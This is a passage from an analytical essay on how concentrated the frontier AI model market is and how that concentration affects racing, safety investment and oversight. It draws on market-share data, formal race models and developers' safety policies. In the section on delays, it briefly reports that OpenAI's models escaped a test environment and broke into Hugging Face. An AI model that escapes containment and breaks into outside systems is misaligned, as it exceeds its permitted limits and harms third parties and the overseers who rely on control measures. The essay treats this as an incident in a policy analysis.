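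A neutrality law could build on existing tests. In the American *Microsoft* case, Microsoft had to support its justification once the government had shown harm, and under the Android Auto ruling, a real threat to a platform's security can justify refusing access. The law could let a developer suspend a customer immediately, then require it to show the evidence to a regulator within a few weeks. The developer would also have to show that its own product was subject to the same limit or had safeguards the customer lacked. The review could be confidential, because published details of a dangerous ability might help attackers.

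## How concentrated the market for frontier models is

A developer can do little harm to an application maker that can buy models from several other suppliers. To measure how many real alternatives there are, economists usually begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by any score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the previous guidelines.

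### What counts as the market

At the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of American companies' spending on language models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. These three shares contribute 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*, from The Pulse by 42neurons, divides the other 12% into 8% for Meta and 4% for several smaller developers. That brings the index to about 2,840, equivalent to a market split equally among about three and a half firms.

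Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a routing service, to calculate a concentration score of only 1,149 for July 2026, equivalent to a market of almost nine equal firms. The largest supplier on OpenRouter had 19% of use. Chinese open-weight models together had about 66%, compared with 1% of companies' use in Menlo's survey.

OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, regardless of their price. If a customer buys 90 million tokens from one model at $1 per million and 10 million from another at $50 per million, the cheaper model has 90% of the use but only 15% of the spending. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to switch models, which is very easy to do there, and its counts exclude companies that buy directly from a developer. Its data are therefore a better guide to what price-conscious programmers do than to where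 most of the money goes.

Menlo's figures have a different weakness, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56% of companies' spending. That share alone puts the score above 3,100. The two investors disagree about who leads, but both sets of figures put the score well above 1,800.

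Other ways of counting widen the range of scores further. Akimitsu reports a score of about 490 based on how many frontier models each organisation released in 2025. The count gives all 164 models the same weight, regardless of how many people used them.

Counting two linked companies as one firm can also nearly double the concentration score. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 at 39%, Microsoft's at 30% and Google's at 7%. Counting them as three firms gives a score of 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting those two companies as one raises the score to 4,810.

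An antitrust authority would define the market by asking which products customers would switch to if prices rose, so measured concentration would depend on the task. For routine work that five equal developers can do, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 2,000. For the hardest legal tasks, if only one developer's newest model could do them, it would be 10,000 until a rival caught up. Coding is in between, at about 3,480 based on Menlo's market-share figures.

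### What company revenue adds

Revenue figures avoid some of the problems with investors' surveys. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 at $80 billion. Patience puts OpenAI's at close to $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that many reports had given. Nobody has published comparable figures for every other developer, but these two are enough for a rough test of concentration.

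If all developers together took in $222 billion a year, Anthropic would have 36% and OpenAI 22.5%, and the squares of those shares would add up to about 1,800. The score could be lower only if the other developers took in more than $92 billion between them, which is more than Anthropic does, and most of them were small. That seems unlikely. The test is rough because both companies' totals include subscriptions as well as API sales, and Patience notes that developers calculate annualised revenue in different ways. But if OpenAI's revenue were really $70 billion, the others would have to take in even more to bring the score below 1,800.

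### Why costs favour a few developers

Korinek and Vipra explain why this market may naturally have few sellers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while each extra request costs relatively little. A developer with more customers therefore spends less per customer. One model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many markets.

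The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on such models had been growing about threefold a year. Korinek and Vipra think this trend could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. (Applied to Gemini Ultra, their growth rate gives about $350 billion in 2030, so a trillion would require even faster growth.)

Competition depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. If developers could together earn $100 billion a year before training costs, and each had to spend $20 billion a year on training to keep up, the market could support five of them. If earnings then doubled but training costs tripled, it could support only three. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

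Data and staff add to the large firms' advantage. By 2024 about 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. This favours companies such as Google and Meta, which own large stores of private data. Developers can also train on text that models have written, but producing it takes more computing power. Researchers like to work where computing power and skilled colleagues are plentiful, so a newcomer often has to pay them extra to leave a market leader.

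Success can also lead to more success. In a data flywheel, for example, a developer with more users gets more data to improve its models, although Korinek and Vipra say that users' data is not the main source of improvement. A developer that is behind may also learn more from each new piece of data than a leader that already has plenty. Using AI to do AI research could have a stronger effect, since the developer with the best model would then build the next one sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

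A market tips when one firm's lead reinforces itself until most of the others give up. Many digital platform markets began with several rivals losing money for years and ended with one or a few survivors earning monopoly profits. AI models have weaker network effects, but habit keeps users from switching, and faster research could widen a leader's advantage. Some weaker developers have given up their independence. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for these deals.

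### Falling prices and free models

Prices have fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports a smaller fall, of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. The figures probably differ partly because Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability, while the OECD's index covers the whole market. The OECD adds that AI agents use many more tokens per task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

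Falling prices don't prove that competition is strong, because efficiency gains explain much of the fall and even a monopolist would pass on some of the saving. If the cost of a task fell from $10 to $1, competing developers would cut the price by about $9, whereas a monopolist might cut it by only half as much.

The OECD provides more direct evidence by counting the developers whose models offer the best performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stayed in the group for only a few months. A developer can qualify by charging a low price, so the count doesn't mean that eight firms have equally capable models.

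Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, because hosting firms compete to offer them at little more than the running cost. Patience argues that these models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Suppose an open-weight model handles a task for $1, and a developer's private model saves the customer another $2 by making fewer mistakes. The developer can charge at most $3, even if no customer uses the open-weight model.

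The limit is weaker for work that open-weight models do badly. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Fable may cost more to run, but some customers evidently don't think cheaper models are good enough for everything.

### Leaders that change places

A concentrated market can still be contestable, meaning that outsiders can enter when prices are high and leave without losing much of their investment. The only airline on a route may keep fares low if others could start flying it next month. Changes in rank among AI developers are one sign of whether the leaders are secure. Most of the business market shares below come from Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, as quoted in Willison (2024), and a later survey by the same firm (Menlo Ventures, 2025).

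| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | not given |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| End of 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |

The mid-2025 shares measure use and the last row measures spending, so small differences between them mean little. The HHI was at least 2,644 at the end of 2023 and at least 2,770 two years later. These figures are close even though OpenAI lost nearly half its share in that time and Anthropic replaced it as the market leader.

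The models also became closer in performance. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users who compared answers preferred the top developer's model to the fourth-ranked developer's only about 58% of the time.

Anthropic's lead isn't secure either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that it could be "fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground in quality while OpenAI's had improved.

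Anthropic and Google were already established developers in 2023. The best example of a new entrant is Elon Musk's xAI, which had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, and Patience calls it Meta's first model at the frontier. That may be generous, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index in November, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison did not include Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version of Meta's model. Three days after releasing Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which can run on two desktop computers.

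A good model doesn't automatically bring customers. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or sales force to sell Muse Wonder to companies. DeepSeek's models drew enormous attention in early 2025, but the Chinese developer had only 1% of companies' model use by mid-year. The newcomers also had unusually rich sources of funding. Meta has its advertising income, xAI had Musk's backing, and Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot.

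### Where the profits go

Persistently high profits would suggest that newcomers can't enter the market. In 2024, many observers thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Anthropic now seems to earn much more than that cost. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. That would leave a gross margin of about 85%, nearly twice the 44% that PitchBook (2026) had estimated for the second quarter before the prospectus appeared.

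The true margin may be lower. Kahn also lists $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research. Together, the two sums exceed the $8.9 billion of total computing costs that Sacra's figures imply for the same period, so at least one must cover something different.

Little of this margin has become profit, because Anthropic spends most of it on developing further models and on other costs. Computing of all kinds took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss. Without about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, Anthropic would still have made a profit. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, or roughly 3.5% of what it took in.

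Developers therefore seem to compete more by spending on better models than by cutting prices to the cost of running them. This changes the argument that developers must move into applications because similar models sell at close to cost. For Anthropic, that argument is convincing only if cost includes training the next model. Spending on that scale also keeps newcomers out, since they would have to match it before they had many customers.

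By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its customers had contracted to buy only $13.8 billion more from it. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, although Anthropic is offering discounts to those that sign fixed multi-year contracts. A rival with a better model could quickly win much of Anthropic's business.

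But Anthropic would compete hard with the rival on price. It has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it, so it would rather sell cheaply than leave processors idle. If Anthropic failed, however, other developers might be able to rent that capacity at a low price.

Newcomers can recover some of what they spend on processors, but not what they spend on training. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents processors to Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December.

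The market is concentrated and only partly contestable. The leading developers can take customers from one another quite easily, and a very rich company can still build a competitive model, but there is little sign that an ordinary start-up could.

### The suppliers that developers share

Having several developers to choose from offers less protection if they all depend on the same suppliers. Akimitsu finds that concentration rises steeply further up the supply chain. Cloud computing has a moderate concentration score of 1,410, but one firm supplies about 86% of AI processors. Three firms make all the high-speed memory they need, giving that market a score of 4,174. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If TSMC's packaging plants stopped,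 every frontier developer would soon have trouble expanding, and switching from one developer to another would not help a customer much.

*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) also describes computing capacity as the most important bottleneck. Even the moderate score for cloud computing may be too reassuring, because a frontier developer needs far more capacity than most cloud customers, and few companies can supply that much. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

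The same companies help finance Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may add up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of the company and Amazon to 12%, but each investor can waive its own limit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners, so these partners' influence probably comes more from supplying computing capacity and money than from votes.

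Google's stake also gives it slightly less reason to compete with Anthropic. If Google owned 14% of Anthropic and its Gemini model took $100 of profit from Claude, Google would lose $14 of that as a shareholder. The HHI doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if the two were entirely separate competitors. A newcomer might have to buy computing capacity from companies that own part of its rivals.

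### Who would pay for market power

Bologa quotes the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton as saying that market power in AI "leads to a double harm". It lowers wages for workers whom AI displaces, and it raises the price of AI.

A company might pay its staff $100 to settle an insurance claim that a model could settle at a cost of $10. Competing developers would charge little more than $10. The staff would lose that work, but the company's prices could fall by nearly $90 per claim, which would benefit the public, including the former staff. A monopolist could charge $95. The company would still replace its staff, but its prices could fall by only $5 per claim, and the developer would keep most of the gain.

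Athey and Scott Morton also warn that market power "limits entry and variety". At $95 per claim, a start-up whose service is worth $50 to its customers couldn't afford to use the model. A high price would protect some jobs, since companies would keep staff who cost less than $95 per claim. For routine claims, rival developers and open-weight models currently make such a price hard to sustain. A developer could charge it more easily for difficult claims that only its newest model could settle.

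## Whether concentration raises or lowers safety investment and racing

A developer with few rivals can spend longer on testing, but it also has less reason to fear losing customers over careless work. Which effect matters more depends partly on the type of danger. A faulty product mostly hurts its users, while a catastrophe could hurt everyone, including the developer's competitors.

### What a large developer has to lose

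One argument for concentration is that a large lead gives a developer time to test its models. A developer can test a model for six months and still release it first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a month ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Profits also help, because a developer that can barely pay its computing bills will be slow to move staff and processors from work that brings in revenue to safety research.

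A large developer also bears more of any loss that hits the whole industry. Suppose an accident at one company would frighten customers away from AI in general, at an expected cost to the industry of $10 billion. A developer with 40% of the market would bear $4 billion of that, and one with 10% would bear $1 billion. If preventing the accident costs $2 billion, only the larger developer would pay out of self-interest. Size matters less for precautions that cost less at a smaller company. If the smaller developer could get the same protection for $500 million because it has fewer processors to monitor, it would pay too.

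However, even a monopolist ignores harm outside its industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't. If the accident above would also cost the public $90 billion, a monopolist would count only a tenth of the total damage.

### What customers can punish

A reputation for safety is worth less to a monopolist, because it mainly wins customers who could have gone elsewhere. In a competitive market, a bank whose AI supplier leaks confidential documents can switch to another, but if there is only one supplier, the bank has to put up with the leaks or do without AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the related point that developers have a profit motive for safety only if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation.

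*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can increase spending on safety. In its model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to talk to customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice damages the agency using it. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

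Competition is a better safeguard against unreliable products than against catastrophes, because customers can punish developers only for problems they notice. A bank will notice leaked documents, but it can't easily tell that a model has become better at helping someone make a weapon. Even if it could, switching suppliers would not protect it from the weapon.

### A lead already won and a prize still to be won

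The argument about time applies to a developer that already has a secure lead. The chance of gaining such a lead has the opposite effect, because it gives every developer a reason to hurry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race in which the winner gets data, skilled staff and customers who find it hard to leave. Competitors might cut safety work until the danger almost outweighs these advantages, so a more valuable prize can lead them to accept more danger.

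A monopoly might be cautious once it exists even if the competition to become the monopolist is reckless. Korinek and Vipra think the market for models could tip towards one firm. A developer that expects this has more to gain from moving fast now than one that expects several firms to keep sharing the market.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines the lead and the prize in one simple model. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

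If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as

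s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

This simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D ≥ e.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, its safety level can be 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. In the second case, the other team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Its expected payoff is the same if it lets the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

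The number of teams affects D/e only because a larger field is more likely to include a team close behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and μ. On average, the capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 equal pieces, so the expected gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, average safety is this gap divided by e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), which matches the paper's formula.

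If μ is larger than e, some leaders have a bigger lead than they need for complete safety. The excess doesn't prevent any more disasters, so the risk is somewhat higher than that formula gives. The right-hand column below uses the paper's second formula, which covers this case, with μ = 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
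| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

In the model, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67% when enmity (e) is 1. Keeping five teams but halving their enmity lowers it by almost exactly as much. Making the prize less one-sided can therefore reduce danger as much as a large increase in concentration. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by the winner to share its gains, which should make losing less bad for the other teams.

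More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, values that make skill much more important than cutting corners, the paper's formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In all these versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, developers that are behind can cause accidents too, and they may take more risks than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A large gap between developers might therefore make the leader more careful and the others less so.

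### Later models of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down and respond to each other at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the better firm's model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits.

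When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader goes only a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or the other firm catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and 10% if both kept pace with safety research. The firms would do better to slow down together if racing carried the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year. Even then, each might race because it expects the other to, so having only two developers doesn't guarantee restraint.

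Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that the danger is greater when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know no team's, but teams in their model could not react to what they saw. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so neither model can be used to predict whether a dominant firm would pay for more of it.

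In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

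For example, three firms might have equal chances of a $600 billion prize, with a 50% risk that the race ends in a disaster costing each of them $300 billion. A firm that races expects to gain $100 billion and lose $150 billion, so it is $50 billion worse off than if nobody raced. If it drops out and the other two carry on with a 45% risk of disaster, it expects to lose $135 billion, so it will stay in.

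This model also qualifies the claim that profits pay for safety. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it makes a disaster less likely below the critical number of firms and more likely above it. Higher profits should therefore help most in a market that already has few developers.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates separately the effects of the commercial prize and of the number of developers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for research that makes models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

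A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. Gan derives the required reduction as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The sensitivity κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The prize therefore accounts for most of the required reduction of about 8.3%.

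| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three but removing the reward for speed lowers it by 63 points. A single developer with no possible rival would accept a month's delay to reduce danger by as little as 0.25%, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. This assumes the monopolist doesn't fear new entrants, but xAI's rapid rise suggests that a dominant developer would have to watch for them.

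Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not that real developers face a contest that strong. The race is riskier than joint restraint because of the prize and because each developer ignores the losses it imposes on the others. The prize accounts for about 65% of the additional risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes these two forces. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for 44%.

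Spending more on safety can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, the three developers normally devote 5% of their computing to safety. If all three had to devote 25%, they would put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, but the faster race would cancel some of the benefit. A dominant developer's larger safety budget is therefore weak evidence of caution unless one also knows how fast it is advancing its capabilities.

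### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies show how they weigh caution against competition. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

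Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and an appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
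- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment is close to D/e in practice, since the amount of caution depends on the size of the lead. It also resembles the leader's behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader pauses until the other firm catches up. None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

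OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly.

Race models give only partial support to Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's model of three developers, when one nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down if a firm credibly commits to caution. But the developers in Gan's model all take the same safety measures, whereas Anthropic worries that less careful companies would take the lead while Anthropic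 lost the ability to do useful safety research.

A commitment also influences others only if they believe it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments. If rivals agree, they have little reason to slow down when Anthropic promises to.

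Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on competition, slow government action, and tests that could not settle whether a model had become dangerous. It said one company might be unable to provide some future protections. As an example of rivalry improving safety, it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one.

Some changes are hard to interpret. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. It said that a few employees able to steal a model would add little to the particular risks the standard was meant to prevent. That may be right, but a company relaxing its standard to move faster could give the same explanation.

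### Delays, ratings and spending

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had more revenue than OpenAI, said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

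This doesn't fit the idea that the market leader can most easily wait. But OpenAI had just suffered a serious incident and Anthropic had not, so their different responses may have had little to do with market position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its newest models from months to days. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) predicts this kind of change, using a model in which competition quickly reduces spending on new tests, so developers discover dangerous abilities later. The paper calls the evidence for this in the real market tentative.

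Employees of several developers also say the pressure is real. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition saying that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They are well placed to judge this pressure, but they can't say whether it would be weaker with three developers than with five.

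Safety ratings do not settle the matter either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Meta was far richer than Anthropic, so money alone does not produce a good grade. The three companies with the best grades also sold the most to businesses. Revenue from those sales may have funded their safety work, or businesses may have preferred careful suppliers.

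Developers publish few comparable figures on their safety spending. One of the clearest is in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. A rival that skipped it could do about a fifth more training on the same processors. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, so the computing it uses should rise with the amount of training.

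*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk makes sense in most of the scenarios it considers. For the United States, 1% would be about $300 billion a year, more than twice the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Even very profitable developers could not pay for that alone.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of concentration, mainly because concentration changed little between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The market was about as concentrated when Anthropic promised to pause as when it abandoned that promise. Over the same period, models became much more capable, the political climate changed and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses. The companies are also too few, and differ too much in their founders, investors and accidents, to provide a good comparison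 group.

### How absorption could change the pressure

If developers take over most applications, the effect on racing will depend on how secure the additional revenue is. Gan's model captures this with π, the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Suppose three developers each have $100 billion of business that they will keep whoever wins, and the winner gets another $300 billion. The prize is then half of the total. Now suppose that taking over applications adds $600 billion. The prize falls to a quarter of the total if each developer gains $200 billion from customers who will stay with it, but rises to three-quarters if the winner gets the whole $600 billion.

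| Where the application revenue goes | Prize share | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional revenue | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Equally to all three, whoever wins | 25% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| To the winner | 75% | 95% | 81.4% |

Gan leaves out the income developers earn from customers during the race, so this is only a rough guide. Egan and colleagues found that consumers often changed AI subscriptions, particularly around major model releases, which makes consumer revenue look more like a prize. Business customers who have put months of work into one supplier's agents are probably less likely to switch. Absorption could therefore increase the pressure in consumer markets while reducing it in business markets.

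Applications may also help a developer get through a pause in training. OpenAI kept working on products for customers while its largest training runs were on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A company that can improve its applications without a new model has something to sell in the meantime, but only until a competitor's new model makes those applications look poor.

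Absorption could improve safety more directly by giving a developer the full benefit of its own safety work. Tsoy finds that a developer may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the gain. Suppose additional safety training costs the developer $10 million and prevents accidents that would cost the travel agencies $16 million. If the developer can recover only half of that saving, $8 million, through higher fees, it won't do the training. It would if it owned the chatbots, because it would then save the whole $16 million. But if its own chatbot had replaced all the others, no competitor could take its customers by offering a safer one.

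A developer that runs its own applications can also see more of what its models do. When an outside code editor sends a request, the developer sees the prompt and the answer but may not learn whether the programmer ran the code or what happened next. With its own coding agent, it can follow the whole task and stop the agent if it starts deleting files. The advantage may be modest, because developers already monitor much outside use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitors its models across most internal and external uses. Seeing a problem also doesn't give a developer a reason to fix it. If the fix would delay a release, a developer in a close race has the same incentive to put it off wherever it found the problem.

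## Whether fewer developers are easier to oversee

A developer that finds a problem in its own model may not fix it unless someone else can insist. Governments, customers, staff and outside evaluators have oversight leverage when they can inspect what a developer does or make it change. When there are only a few developers, these groups have fewer companies to watch, but each company is harder for them to do without.

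### Fewer inspections and a single off switch

In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). If each review takes the full 30 days and occupies one team of government experts, a team can do twelve reviews a year, enough for six developers that each release two major models a year. Sixteen such developers would need three teams, and the government would have to recruit their members from people the developers also want to hire.

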